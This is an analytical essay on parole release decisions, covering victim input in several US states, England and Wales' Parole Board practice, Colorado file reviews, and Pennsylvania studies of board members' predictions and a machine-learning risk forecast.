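Some states notify victims of a hearing automatically. Others do so only if the victim has asked a particular office in a particular way, according to a Lewis & Clark Law School guide to victims' input. In some places, the statement a victim made at sentencing stays in the prisoner's file, so a board may read an account from many years earlier. The New Jersey State Parole Board must consider testimony from victims of first- and second-degree crimes who choose to give it. The board keeps their statements confidential, and they don't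 meet the prisoner.

Alabama's parole hearings are unusual because the prisoner does not attend. The Code of Alabama's *Submission of victim's statement into prisoner's records* (2013) gives victims the right to attend and speak, and they can also write to the board, according to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Victim Services*. Wang notes that members of the public may speak for or against release, so both the victim's family and the prisoner's family can address the board. In 2025 the board agreed to accept videos in which prisoners make their case, but they still can't reply to what others say about them. Alabama's score sheet adds points for opposition, so the victim's view counts even before anyone speaks.

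### Pennsylvania, Alabama and Nebraska

The most direct comparison of victims' input with a release guideline comes from Pennsylvania. Parsonage, Bernat and Helfgott (1992), in *Victim Impact Testimony and Pennsylvania's Parole Decision Making Process*, took a random sample of 100 cases from 1989 in which a victim had testified, orally or in writing, and another of 100 cases without testimony. All were first reviews. Later writers often date the study 1994.

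According to the summary in *Victim Participatory Rights in Parole* (Polowek, 2005), the board refused parole in 43 percent of the cases with testimony and 7 percent of those without it. The guideline would have led to refusal in about 10 percent. In the cases with testimony, denials against the guideline therefore exceeded releases against it by about 33 per 100 decisions, while in the other cases releases against it were slightly more common. The guideline classed more people as poor risks in the comparison group, so the prisoners whose victims testified were not worse risks by that measure.

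Parsonage and colleagues then used discriminant analysis, which finds the factors that best separate two groups, to compare applicants who were refused parole with those who were granted it. Victim testimony separated the groups best, ahead of poor conduct in prison, physical injury to the victim and the number of earlier convictions. Of the victims who testified, 73 percent strongly objected to release.

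Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole* describes a 1997 study by Smith, Watkins and Morgan of 316 people in Alabama who had injured someone in a violent crime and had parole hearings between June 1993 and May 1994. The board refused parole more often as the number of letters opposing release rose, and a victim's attendance at the hearing had more effect than letters. Letters supporting release had little effect.

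According to Alagood, the only statistically significant predictors in the 1997 study were input from the victim's side and from the prisoner's side. The crime's seriousness, the disciplinary record and completed programs were not significant. Alabama's board may still have considered seriousness, since everyone in the sample had committed a violent crime that injured someone, and these cases differed less in seriousness than the board's whole caseload did.

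Kathryn Morgan and Brent Smith published another Alabama study in 2005 and again found that denials rose with victim participation. Caplan describes it as a reanalysis of the 1997 data, but it used the files of 762 people with Class A felonies, more than twice as many people as in the 1997 data. Victim participation predicted the parole decision better than prison conduct or program participation did.

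Proctor's 1999 study sampled 361 prisoners in Nebraska. Caplan reports that they were four times less likely to get parole if someone came to the hearing to oppose it.

### New Jersey and the reasons for disagreement

Caplan (2010), in *Parole release decisions*, got a different result in New Jersey. Victim input did not significantly predict release once the analysis included prison conduct, crime severity and criminal history, all of which were significant. A companion article, *Parole Release Decisions* (2010), gives the sample as 820 parole-eligible people, chosen to be representative. Spoken input had more effect than written input, but neither effect was significant. A study of this size could miss a modest effect, so the result doesn't prove that victims had no influence.

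Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. The Alabama researchers studied only serious crimes, where victims have the most harm to describe. Caplan's sample also covered ordinary cases, and a letter about a burglary probably influences a board less than a bereaved mother's statement. The companion article concludes that results from one type of offender or one state's board don't apply to others.

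State rules may also affect how much a victim's objection matters. A 1979 New Jersey law tried to limit the board's discretion by requiring release at first eligibility unless there was good evidence that the person would commit another crime, so an objection was less able to change the decision. Pennsylvania's board refused few people at a first hearing in that period, so testimony could raise the refusal rate a lot.

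The severity of the crime confounds all of these studies, because victims come forward more often after grave crimes and boards also refuse parole more often after them. If a board refused parole to 40 percent of people who committed grave crimes and 10 percent of the rest, without ever reading a victim's letter, it would still refuse parole more often in cases where victims had written.

| | Victim sent a statement | No statement |
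|---|---|---|
| Grave crimes | 24 of 60 refused | 16 of 40 refused |
| Less grave crimes | 1 of 10 refused | 9 of 90 refused |
| **All cases** | **25 of 70 refused (36%)** | **25 of 130 refused (19%)** |

The raw gap is 17 points, although the statements had no effect at all. Researchers deal with this by comparing cases with similar crimes, but their categories are coarse. The Pennsylvania analysis recorded whether the victim was injured, which puts a broken finger and permanent paralysis in the same group. If the paralyzed victim is likelier to testify, some of the crime's effect will still look like an effect of the testimony. (The bias can also run the other way. Victims may make more effort to object when release looks likely, which would hide part of their influence.)

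Still, the confound would have to be very strong to explain the Pennsylvania result. The board refused parole six times as often when victims testified as when they did not, and the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for the crime and the risk of reoffending. Opposition from victims probably raised refusals in serious cases there, though the exact size of the effect is unknown.

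### What board members think victims are for

Polowek, who sat on a parole board, studied 62 board members and chairs, about 60 percent of them American and the rest Canadian. Forty-eight members filled in a questionnaire, four chairs gave their views, and ten Canadian members let Polowek observe or interview them.

Parole board members disagreed about what victims should contribute. Some wanted to hear how the crime had affected the victim, or which release conditions would keep the victim safe. Others used what victims said to judge the prisoner's risk, would listen to anything the victim wished to say, or wanted the victim's opinion on whether to release the prisoner. Some hoped the hearing would help the victim and prisoner reconcile, while others saw little or no place for victims at this stage.

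Of 50 members who answered, 41 saw dangers in victims' involvement, such as a wish for revenge or a strain on members' objectivity. Three of the four chairs saw no dangers. Polowek writes in the text that most members opposed letting victims speak at hearings, but the breakdowns by gender and political orientation show majorities in favor (28 of 44 and 26 of 42), so the labels in one table were probably swapped.

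Members ranked victim information 14th of 18 factors, two places below actuarial risk scores and one above expressed remorse. Yet 21 of the 41 who answered could recall a case in which it had been a significant factor. Both can be true if victim information matters a great deal in only a few cases. The cases they recalled mostly involved great brutality, lasting injury, or a victim with current fears about the prisoner. Nineteen of the 48 members thought some colleagues gave victims too much weight.

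All 12 women who rated victim information called it important, compared with 17 of 30 men. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that a victim's objection could count for more with some panels than with others.

Polowek also saw members behave differently when a victim was present. At one such hearing, the lead member explained at length that the board's job was to protect the community and judge risk, a point the same members did not emphasize at other hearings that day. They then spent more time than usual on the crime and the harm it had done. Some members said they watched how the prisoner responded to the victim for signs of remorse or a lack of it. Judging remorse this way has the same weakness as judging it from demeanor in California, and a prisoner facing the victim has even more reason to be nervous.

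### Information, standing and luck

Victims sometimes know things that no risk score includes. A prisoner may be sending threats through relatives, or planning to live on the victim's street. Members in Polowek's study recalled allegations of continuing harassment and clear danger to a particular person. In stalking and domestic violence cases, the victim may learn that a parolee has broken a rule before the parole officer does. A recent threat against one person is a good reason for a board to override a low risk score and refuse release.

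Victims can also give the board new information about the crime itself, rather than about future danger. One member described a woman who told the board how a man had held and beaten her for ten hours. Medical reports confirmed details that the court documents had left out, and the board reversed its decision to release him and kept him until his sentence ended. Her account corrected the record of the crime. It is less clear how much it changed the prediction of his future danger, although violence lasting ten hours may also be evidence about him.

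Supporters of victims' rights also argue that victims deserve a hearing whether or not their statements help the board predict anything. A presidential task force wrote in 1982 that the victim has "a real and personal interest in the imposition of a just penalty." This argument is strongest where the law lets a board consider punishment, as New York's does. Where members may judge only future danger, they can't deny release because of a victim's interest in a just penalty.

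The main objection to weighing victim statements is that release should not depend on luck. Two men with the same crime, risk score and prison record may come before a board on the same day. One man's victim has died without relatives, or the state can't find her, while the other man's victim attends every hearing. If the board keeps the second man in prison for that reason, the difference in outcome has nothing to do with what either man has done or will do.

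The Canadian Resource Centre for Victims of Crime has replied that victims don't choose to be victims, and that any difficulty they cause an offender results from the offender's own act. But an offender whose victim stays silent is just as responsible for having a victim, so this argument can't justify treating him differently from an offender whose victim speaks.

Making release depend on forgiveness also burdens victims. Polowek recounts a hearing about a fatal car crash, at which the sister of the person killed came to think release was fair. The board had received more than 5,000 signatures opposing release, and she had to go home and live among people who were outraged by a decision she accepted. Other board members worried about advocacy groups that track down victims who have moved on and ask them to relive the crime to keep someone in prison.

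It isn't clear that taking part in parole decisions makes victims feel better. Most of the research concerns sentencing. An early study found that victims who made statements were more satisfied with the sentence, but most later studies did not. In South Australia, victims who thought officials had ignored their statements were less satisfied than those who had expected nothing. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Victim submissions to parole boards* warns that the same disappointment is likely at parole if victims expect too much.

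*An Uncertain Participant* (2021) proposes that boards count victims' input only when it provides information rather than emotion. The information would have to show that the prisoner is not rehabilitated or that the judge's minimum sentence did not reflect the harm. A board that may consider only risk could use information about rehabilitation but not about the sentence. Boards would also need a way to check facts, which is harder in most states because they limit the prisoner's access to victims' input, and he can't correct an error he never sees. Alagood suggests giving prisoners a lawyer when the board expects opposition.

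In *Parole, Victim Impact Evidence, and Race*, Karteron (2022) suggests that ending victims' participation in release hearings may be justified. Karteron argues that their participation has limited relevance and may carry more weight when the victim is white, as research on the death penalty would suggest, but calls for data on whether this happens at parole. Ending participation altogether would deprive boards of victims' reports of threats. Boards could instead ask victims about recent contact, threats and the release conditions they need, but not whether the prisoner should be released.

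### England and Wales since 2024

England and Wales have been giving victims more access to the parole process but no say in the result. The Parole Board's *Victim Observers* (2025) states that the board's sole focus is the risk of serious harm and that it plays no part in punishment. Victims may submit a personal statement about the effects of the crime. According to the government's *Guide to parole for victims of crime*, they may also ask for conditions that concern them, such as a ban on contact or an area the person must not enter. They can request a summary of the decision, but only the prisoner or the justice secretary can apply to have the decision reconsidered.

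Since April 1, 2025, victims throughout England and Wales have been able to apply to watch a private hearing. Victims had observed 59 hearings in a pilot that began in late 2022. The Parole Board's *Position Statement on Victim Observers* (2025) sets a presumption in favor of letting them observe, which lasts until the review ends. BBC News' *Victims will be able to attend offenders' parole hearings* reports that they watch remotely and that parts of the discussion about managing the prisoner's risk stay private. One victim told the BBC that seeing the care the board took had given her confidence in how the authorities would manage the offender after release.

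Nobody seems to have published a comparison of English release rates with and without observers. In Canada, which had opened its hearings to observers earlier, 57 board members were asked in 1993 whether this had affected their decisions. Most thought it had not, but eight thought it had. About half said that they prepared more or explained more at the hearing, according to Polowek. Members may not notice when they are influenced, so their answers are weak evidence that observers leave decisions unchanged.

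Since June 25, 2025, victims have also been able to submit and read out statements at mental health tribunals that consider releasing certain offenders from hospital (Victims' Commissioner, 2025). The Victims and Courts Act became law on April 29, 2026. The *Victims and Courts Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe plans to bring more victims into the scheme that keeps them informed during an offender's sentence, and to give others a clear way to ask about the offender's release. If more victims learn of upcoming reviews, panels will probably receive more statements about harm that they may not treat as a reason for further punishment.

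## England and Wales: members' views of risk assessment, and decisions made on paper

Victims in England and Wales can now watch a parole hearing, but the panel may decide only whether the prisoner is too dangerous to release. Members who have described in interviews how they make that judgment put less emphasis on risk scores than one might expect.

### How the board works

The Parole Board for England and Wales is independent of the government and acts as a court. Most prisoners are released automatically and never come before it. The justice secretary refers the rest, including people serving life sentences and many who have been recalled (returned to prison for breaking the conditions of their release). According to the Parole Board's *Application for a Public Hearing in the case of Romeo Cummins* (2026), prisoners reach the board only after serving the minimum period for punishment.

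The release test concerns only public protection. Under a 2012 law, the board had to be satisfied that it was "no longer necessary for the protection of the public" to confine the person. The newer test, which the High Court applied to Glyn Razzell, is whether the risk of serious harm is more than minimal.

Members decide some cases at an oral hearing and others "on the papers," from a file of documents. In 2024/25 the Parole Board directed the release of 3,872 prisoners and refused 12,790, a release rate of 23 percent. A year earlier it directed the release of 4,370 and refused 11,355, a rate of 28 percent. These totals combine paper and oral decisions, which have very different release rates.

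### What members say they consider

For *To Parole or Not to Parole?* (2018), Lackenby interviewed 33 experienced members, about a fifth of the board, in 2016 and early 2017. Lackenby is a psychologist and a board member, which may have helped the interviewees speak freely, but it also means that Lackenby was sorting colleagues' answers into themes.

Members said they wanted to understand why a prisoner had offended, whether he had changed, and whether probation staff could manage him outside. One chair described an easy case, a man who had got drunk, got into a fight and killed somebody. The man could give "an understandable story" of the crime. He had also spent four years in an open prison without trouble, gone on about 15 home leaves and worked in the community for nine months.

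Risk scores are not among the themes that Lackenby drew from the interviews, though some of the facts that scores rely on are, such as previous offenses. Members may use much of the same information without thinking of it as a score, or they may take the score for granted and talk about what is harder to judge. The themes show what members chose to stress, so a score could have influenced members who didn't mention it.

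They did stress the quality of the probation officer who would supervise the person, which no score measures. A psychologist on the board said that a complex case is much easier to release if the officer "knows the case inside out" than if the officer is new to the job. This is sensible to consider, since close supervision may well lower the risk, but two equally risky prisoners can then get different decisions because one has a more experienced officer. Members admitted that their own attitude to risk, their past experiences and their colleagues on the panel could also affect the outcome.

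Lackenby also reviewed 59 research papers on parole decisions in various countries. The papers identified many things that lower a prisoner's chances of parole, including a severe crime, a long criminal record, denial, misconduct, drug use and having nowhere to live. They were much less clear about what raises those chances. A bad prison record or an unfinished program hurt, but a clean record or a finished program did not reliably help. Critics of Alabama's score sheet complained of the same imbalance.

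### Psychologists' reports are not scores

When English members speak of "risk assessment," they may mean either a score from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation staff complete, or a psychologist's written report. They seem to trust the report more. In a separate set of interviews with 11 psychologists, 10 prisoners serving indeterminate sentences and 8 board members, the members said they gave psychologists' reports a lot of weight and particularly valued the formulation, an explanation of how the prisoner came to offend. One member sometimes asked for a report on a prisoner with no obvious psychological problem, just to get that explanation.

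The prisoners agreed that the reports were powerful, and resented it. One called psychologists "the quiet ones with the power." They objected most to reports by people who had spent little time with them. Some psychologists found the responsibility stressful, and there were signs that it made them more cautious in their recommendations. If so, a panel that follows the report and adds its own caution may be allowing for the same concern twice.

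Eight members are too few to represent the board, and what they said doesn't quite fit other evidence. Forde's 2014 doctoral thesis on life-sentence prisoners found that panels' decisions agreed most often with the probation officer's recommendation. Both could be true, because psychologists often have to submit their reports weeks before other staff, who can then draw on them. When a psychologist and a probation officer agree, the probation officer may be repeating the psychologist's opinion.

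### Trusting scores, citing them and doubting them

American evidence on attitudes comes mostly from the people who lead boards. In the 2015 survey by Ruhland and colleagues, 87 percent of 31 chairs agreed that actuarial tools were essential to making informed release decisions. Most also thought that guidelines made decisions fairer and more consistent, yet 45 percent said that guidelines limited members' discretion too much. It is easy to approve of a tool in general and still not want it to decide the case in front of you. Their ranking of the risk score behind the crime and the prisoner's record points the same way. (Some wariness was reasonable, since about a quarter of the instruments in use had not been validated on the state's own prisoners.)

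Other members doubt the scores themselves. English members who decided cases on paper knew that the tools describe groups, not individuals, and some preferred the probation officer's judgment. "You cannot ignore those risk assessments," one said, "but OASys is only as good as its input." The criticism is fair because probation staff fill in OASys by hand, but the officer's opinion depends on much of the same information. By contrast, a practitioner, Mehta, complained in 2008 that the board relied too heavily on actuarial tools.

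Members can also use a score to support a decision they made on other grounds. Colorado's records suggest that this happens, since members there cite high scores when they refuse parole against the guideline and low scores when they grant it. Nobody seems to have counted how many members trust scores, doubt them or cite them selectively, and the same member might do all three in different cases.

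Members may differ as much in what they mean by their reasons as in how they view risk scores. In *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members*, Ruhland (2020) interviewed board members to study how their beliefs about the purpose of parole shape the factors they use. Ruhland argues that decisions may depend heavily on the beliefs of whoever conducts the interview. For example, two members might both say they look for rehabilitation, when one means completed classes and the other means remorse.

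Members' descriptions of their own decisions can be wrong. Mark Pogrebin worked on a 1986 study of Colorado's board, which found that most members denied following any policy and said they treated each case on its merits, though their decisions fitted a pattern set by earlier cases. For *Denial of Parole*, West-Smith, Pogrebin and Poole (2000) observed the same board's hearings over three months in 1998 and analyzed letters from 128 prisoners it had refused parole. They concluded that members relied more on intuition than on structured guidelines.

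Almost half of the letters that an advocacy group collected from people refused parole mentioned too little time served as a reason. One prisoner wrote that, under the state's assessment, anyone who had served enough time and scored 14 or less was promised parole, and added, "This does not happen." Because the group collected letters only from people who had been refused, the letters can't show how often the board ignored a low score.

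### Recalled prisoners and the single member

English members' decisions on recalled prisoners are a better test of whether members act as they say they do. Around 2017, the board reviewed nearly 10,000 recalled prisoners serving fixed sentences each year. A single member first read the file and could release the person, refuse, ask for more information or send the case to an oral hearing. Most cases ended at this stage with a refusal. The prisoner then got no further review unless at least 12 months of the sentence remained.

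Members released 3.8 percent of these prisoners in decisions made on paper, down from 10 percent in 2011. At oral hearings, they released over 50 percent of the same type of prisoner.

A researcher who also sat on the board interviewed 20 members about these decisions and held focus groups with seven more. These 27 members made up over 40 percent of those who did this work. All the interviewees said the board's job was to protect the public, and they cared more about serious harm than about reoffending in general. At least as many worried about keeping a safe person in prison as about releasing someone who then committed a serious crime.

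Nearly all of the members greatly overestimated the release rate and were surprised by the true figure. They acknowledged that their own rates were about the same as everyone else's, but most still thought they were more cautious than their colleagues. They had little way of checking this, because they did not routinely see other members' written decisions and got no feedback on how their own turned out.

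Much of the caution came from what was in the file. It usually contained the probation officer's request for the recall, a second report by the same officer, the prisoner's earlier convictions and the release conditions. The second report was due 14 days after the recall, often before the officer had spoken to the prisoner. Prisoners seldom sent in their own account, and the prison seldom sent anything. The member therefore had a list of allegations from the service that had asked for the recall. Most members followed the officer's recommendation. One said it would take "a brave Parole Board member" to release someone on the papers against it.

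The members valued their independence, but a file like this gives them little on which to base their own judgment. The board's rules allowed 14 weeks for a decision, but a working agreement with the government had cut this to 14 days. Members could adjourn to ask for more documents, but some had stopped doing so because the documents arrived late.

Members also disagreed about what a recall showed. Some took it as proof that supervision had failed. Others thought supervision had worked, because the officer had noticed the rising risk in time, and they counted the recall in favor of another release. A risk score would not settle this disagreement, since both sides accepted the facts.

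### Why the gap between paper and oral decisions is misleading

Much of the gap between 3.8 percent on paper and over 50 percent at oral hearings comes from how members sort the cases, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that prisoners do better when they can speak. If members send the promising cases to a hearing, most of the cases left to decide on paper have little chance of success. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held in *Osborn* that fairness often requires an oral hearing for a prisoner who asks for one. Members sent 42 recalled prisoners with fixed sentences to oral hearings in 2012/13 and 1,757 about four years later.

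The paper release rate for recalled prisoners fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016/17, but their overall chance of release may not have fallen at all. In 2016/17 the board issued 6,873 refusals on the papers, and a release rate of 3.8 percent implies about 270 paper releases. If half of the 1,757 people sent to oral hearings were released, that adds about 880. On this rough calculation, around 13 percent of recalled prisoners would have won release by either route, compared with perhaps 10 percent in 2011, when almost all decisions were on paper.

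Three changes also complicate the comparison over time. Since 2008 many recalls have been for a fixed term, after which the person leaves prison without a board decision, and from 2012 the justice secretary released more people directly. Both changes took easier cases away from the board. After the legal test changed in 2012, members could no longer weigh the benefits of continued supervision against the risk.

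An oral hearing takes place months after a paper review. By then, the problem that led to the recall may have passed, the officer has usually met the prisoner, and there may be a new supervision plan. Members can also question the prisoner and the officer. Any of these differences could raise the release rate. A paper review held three months later with a full file might lead to a release rate nearly as high.

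Paper reviews will probably become a smaller part of the board's work, even though recalls are high. Thompson and Jones (2026), in *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding*, report 52,716 recalls in the year to June 2026. The Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released in the first half* (2026) reports 12,338 recalls and 12,278 releases for April to June. But according to the Parole Board's *Our strategy for 2025-2028* (2025, updated April 2026), the Sentencing Act 2026 replaces most open-ended recalls with fixed-term ones, so fewer will need a board decision. The remaining cases should be harder, and the release rate could drop again even if no member becomes stricter.

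The board also decides some of its best-known cases on paper. In April, a panel reviewed the papers and refused to release John Worboys, a serial sex offender, or move him to an open prison (Parole Board, *Redacted decision in the case of John Worboys*, 2026).

### Minutes, caseloads and screens

Some hearings take little longer than reading the file carefully. In the Colorado hearings that West-Smith and colleagues watched, a typical case took 10 to 15 minutes, including the case manager's summary and the discussion after the prisoner had left the room. Razzell's hearing in England took two days. The Colorado members asked mainly about the crimes and their causes. They seldom asked about the classes prisoners had taken, which the prisoners wanted to talk about.

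The number of cases a member decides in a day is harder to establish. Wang writes that many boards with only a few members must process hundreds of decisions a week. Ford reports that Colorado's board conducts 25,000 to 30,000 hearings and reviews a year. If nine members shared them equally over 250 working days, each would handle 11 to 13 a day. Contract officers take some of these, which lowers the figure, but full-board reviews occupy several members at once, which raises it. In New York, each commissioner handles about 1,000 cases a year, or about four per working day.

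Parole Board members in England and Wales have a much lighter load of oral hearings. The Board held 8,835 in 2025/26 and had 385 members at the end of that year. Even if three members had sat on every panel, each would have heard an average of about 70 cases, on top of any paper reviews.

Nearly all of those English hearings were online. The Parole Board paused hearings in prisons in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts for 2021/22* (2022), most hearings that year took place by telephone and video. The share online reached 96 percent in 2025/26, compared with less than 1 percent ten years earlier. American boards made the change sooner. In 2015, as many of them allowed video interviews as in-person ones. Wang found that 28 of 35 states now offer some kind of face-to-face hearing, but 11 of them hold most or all of their hearings by video.

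Wang objects that video makes it harder to show emotion, make eye contact and build trust. This may be true, and it matters for whether prisoners feel heard, but it is less clear that it makes the decision worse. In Ruback and Hopper's 1986 test, meeting the prisoner made parole interviewers' predictions less accurate. By hiding some of the prisoner's manner, video could remove misleading signals along with useful ones.

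In the survey by Ruhland and colleagues, board chairs said they give these signals little weight, ranking the prisoner's demeanor 13th of 17 factors and the prisoner's testimony 14th. If that reflects how they decide, meeting the prisoner should make little difference. But Colorado members often cited the prisoner's attitude or presentation when they refused parole against the guideline. The interview also has purposes besides prediction, since 36 of 39 boards said they use it to encourage people to change.

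### Colorado's file reviews

In Colorado, a member may choose a file review if no victim has to be notified and the case meets other conditions, such as low risk or a mandatory release date within six months. The same members, using the same guideline, therefore judged some people from documents alone and others after an interview, so the two groups can be compared. The second column below is Ford's figures for all single-member cases in fiscal 2023 minus his figures for file reviews.

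| | File review | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with guideline advice | 655 | 2,898 |
| Very low risk | 73% | 29% |
| Low readiness | 46% | 41% |
| Guideline suggested release | 81% | 50% |
| Parole granted | 49% | 30% |
| Denials against the guideline, share of suggested releases | 41% | 50% |
| Denials that put the person off to a later hearing, share of suggested releases | 6% | 36% |

In Colorado, members refused parole after a file review to 215 of the 529 people whom the guideline suggested releasing, or 41 percent, although most people in the file reviews were in the lowest risk group. This rate was still lower than the rate for people whom members interviewed, which is the opposite of the pattern in England.

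In 181 of the 215 denials, the member let the person wait for a mandatory release date that would come before the next hearing. Only the other 34 people, about one in 16 of those whom the guideline favored, had to wait for another parole hearing. Members still mainly cited risk, weak parole plans and untreated needs when they refused the 215. These may have been their real reasons, or they may have picked acceptable ones because they didn't want to bother processing a release a few weeks early.

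The time left before mandatory release had a large effect.

| Time until mandatory release date | File reviews | Granted parole |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 176 | 22% |
| 4 to 6 months | 162 | 36% |
| 7 to 14 months | 116 | 57% |
| More than 14 months | 201 | 79% |

Members granted parole least often to people who were about to leave anyway. A fear of reoffending can't easily explain this pattern, since everyone in the top row was going to be out within three months whatever the member decided. The practical difficulty of arranging an early release explains it better, and so does the small benefit. It also shows that a refusal on paper is sometimes an administrative choice that the data record as an override. (Who qualifies may matter too, because people near their date can get a file review without being low-risk, while those with years to go usually have to qualify in some other way.)

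The change in grant rates for file reviews is the best evidence that which prisoners are reviewed matters more than the lack of an interview. Members granted parole in 10 of 269 file reviews (4 percent) in fiscal 2014 and in 318 of 579 (55 percent) in fiscal 2021. They interviewed nobody in either year, but the rules on who could have a file review had changed. Before a 2015 law, the board could use one for prisoners with a recent disciplinary conviction, who were poor candidates for parole. In August 2017 it began "fast-track" reviews of low-risk prisoners.

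No study cited here isolates the effect of using a file review instead of an interview. A member who chooses between them has already made some judgment about the case, and the law also limits the choice. In Colorado, people whose victims must be notified can't have a file review, so the interviewed group includes more of the cases in which a victim might object. Referral to the full board also removes some of the strongest file-review candidates from these figures.

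English researchers could have compared hearings before and after the sudden move to remote hearings in March 2020, but the pandemic changed prisons, probation and the supply of programs at the same time. Delegates at the Parole Board's November 2025 conference in Cambridge were still asking for a comparison of outcomes between remote and in-person hearings, according to the board's *Research Conference November 2025 Summary Report*. Some thought that the existing data were out of date and that training had since eased some of the concerns. They also suggested letting prisoners say which format they prefer. That would be fairer but would make the effect harder to measure, because prisoners who ask to appear in person may differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning similar cases to video or in-person hearings would give a clear answer.

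## Pennsylvania: members' own predictions and the effect of showing them forecasts

The English members rarely learned how their decisions turned out. In Pennsylvania, two sets of researchers have studied how well board members predict what happens after release, and whether a forecast helps them. In 1977 and 1978, members recorded their predictions right after each interview, and researchers compared them with what had happened a year after release. Thirty-five years later, the board began giving members a computer forecast for each prisoner.

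### What members wrote after each interview

Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, studied 1,035 interviews, nearly all held shortly before the prisoner's minimum sentence ended. Prison staff first recommended release or refusal. A case analyst employed by the board then summarized the file and made a second recommendation. One of the five board members then spent 5 to 10 minutes on the file and interviewed the prisoner. The other members had to approve the interviewer's recommendation but changed only one, so the interviewer in effect decided. The board granted parole in 84.7 percent of cases, excluding postponed ones.

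After each interview, the member filled in a two-page questionnaire that included ratings of the prisoner's discipline, prognosis under supervision, risk of any future crime and risk of a dangerous one. In the first 272 cases, members also wrote what they thought had caused the crime. The researchers sorted these answers into personal traits, drugs, alcohol, money and environment, which included bad company. Members gave worse prognoses when they blamed personal traits, drugs or alcohol. California's commissioners want prisoners to trace the crime to something in themselves, but in Pennsylvania, members who explained the crime that way were more pessimistic about the prisoner.

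The case analyst's recommendation and the member's ratings of discipline and prognosis predicted most decisions. The seriousness of the crime did not help predict them. Carroll and colleagues explain that members regarded the judge's minimum sentence as the punishment for the crime, and that the board used parole to punish misconduct in prison because Pennsylvania had no "good time" credit that prison officials could take away.

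The ratings may not show how members reached their decisions. A member who had already decided to refuse someone for misconduct could have lowered the prognosis rating to match. Among people granted parole, where there was no refusal to justify, discipline was only weakly linked to prognosis and risk.

### One year after release

Pennsylvania's parole board followed 838 people for a year after paroling them. In that time, 10.5 percent had a new criminal conviction and 13.1 percent had a technical violation (breaking a parole rule without committing a crime). The board classed 25.5 percent as failures, mostly because they had returned to prison or disappeared.

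Carroll and colleagues tested whether seven judgments predicted four outcomes. The judgments were four of the member's ratings, the member's first decision, and the recommendations of the prison staff and the analyst. None significantly predicted any outcome. The largest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among 28 correlations, chance alone would usually produce at least one that large. People whom a member had first refused and the board later paroled did about as well as those paroled at once.

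Members did better at predicting how serious new crimes would be. Among the 88 people with new convictions, those whom members had rated as more prone to assault tended to have committed more serious crimes (a correlation of 0.27).

This comparison may be unfair to members for three reasons. First, the follow-up excluded 34 percent of the people with a poor prognosis and 10 percent of the others, often because they had not won parole. Some of the riskiest people are therefore missing, though most people with a poor prognosis were included. Second, members had given favorable ratings to more than 85 percent of applicants, so the ratings varied little, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything. Third, if parole officers watched the riskiest people more closely and this worked, correct predictions would look wrong. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility but think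 research on supervision gives it little support.

Members relied heavily on prison discipline, which was part of the problem. People who broke minor prison rules were more likely to break parole rules, but not more likely to commit new crimes.

### A simple formula did better, but not well

The board's research staff then built a statistical model to predict failure from whether the original crime was a property offense, how many convictions the person had, and how many minor rules (such as playing a radio too loud) he had broken in his last year in prison. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with failure, so it explained about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. The best of the members' judgments explained less than half of 1 percent.

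The formula was still weak, classifying no more people correctly than a guess that everyone would succeed. The staff also seem to have tested it on the same people they used to build it, which normally overstates accuracy. Formulas could do somewhat better than Pennsylvania's. For example, a nine-item score that the U.S. Parole Commission used in the 1970s reached a correlation of about 0.3, which held in a separate validation sample.

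A separate model of new convictions included members' ratings of the person's alcohol problems. Members therefore noticed at least one thing that mattered, but they didn't use it well in their overall predictions. This suggests that a board could have members record what they observe and use a formula to combine the facts.

The board introduced a guideline in 1979 and revised it in 1981, basing the prognosis on earlier convictions, offense type and age. It still ranked prison conduct first.

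Other people's opinions about risk influenced members. In a 1980 experiment, Carroll gave parole interviewers case files that differed only in whether the analyst had called the person a good or a poor risk. The label changed the interviewers' own risk ratings and their recommendations.

### The three-way forecast

After parolees shot and killed two police officers in 2008, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system. A federal grant then paid for a new forecasting tool. Berk (2016), who helped develop the tool, evaluated it in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*. The tool uses a random forest, which classifies a person by combining the classifications of many decision trees built from past cases.

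Members saw one of three forecasts for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. Each forecast came with a reliability grade, which was high if more than half of the trees agreed on the forecast and low if fewer than 40 percent did. According to the journal version, Berk's *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (2017), the board decided which crimes counted as violent and how much worse one kind of error was than another. Berk also says that the tool was much more accurate than the LSI-R, which the board already used, and that this soon won over skeptical members.

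The board phased in the forecasts from July 2012. Staff could not always assemble the data before an interview, so members decided some cases with a forecast and some without one. Staff calculated the missing forecasts later, which let Berk compare similar prisoners whose cases were decided with and without a forecast. If delays in the data were unrelated to the prisoner, this comparison would be close to a randomized experiment.

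The two groups were alike in age, race, LSI-R score and number of past arrests. But 54 percent of the group with forecasts had a violent current offense, compared with 34 percent of the other group, because staff had prioritized violent cases. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016), a longer report on the same project, adds that board members interviewed the people with violent offenses while hearing examiners interviewed the rest. The groups therefore differed in who made the decision as well as in the crime. To account for this, Berk analyzes violent and nonviolent cases separately.

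### Decisions with and without a forecast

Among 14,283 people at their first parole hearing, the board paroled 62 percent of those without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. The share of violent cases was 20 points higher in the group with forecasts, and the board's grant rate in violent cases was about 10 points lower, which would explain about half of this gap. The forecasts had little effect on the overall number of people released.

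The next table shows grant rates for people whose forecasts had high reliability. The "not shown" columns cover cases in which staff calculated the forecast too late for the hearing.

| Forecast | Nonviolent offense, not shown | Nonviolent offense, shown | Violent offense, not shown | Violent offense, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
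| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

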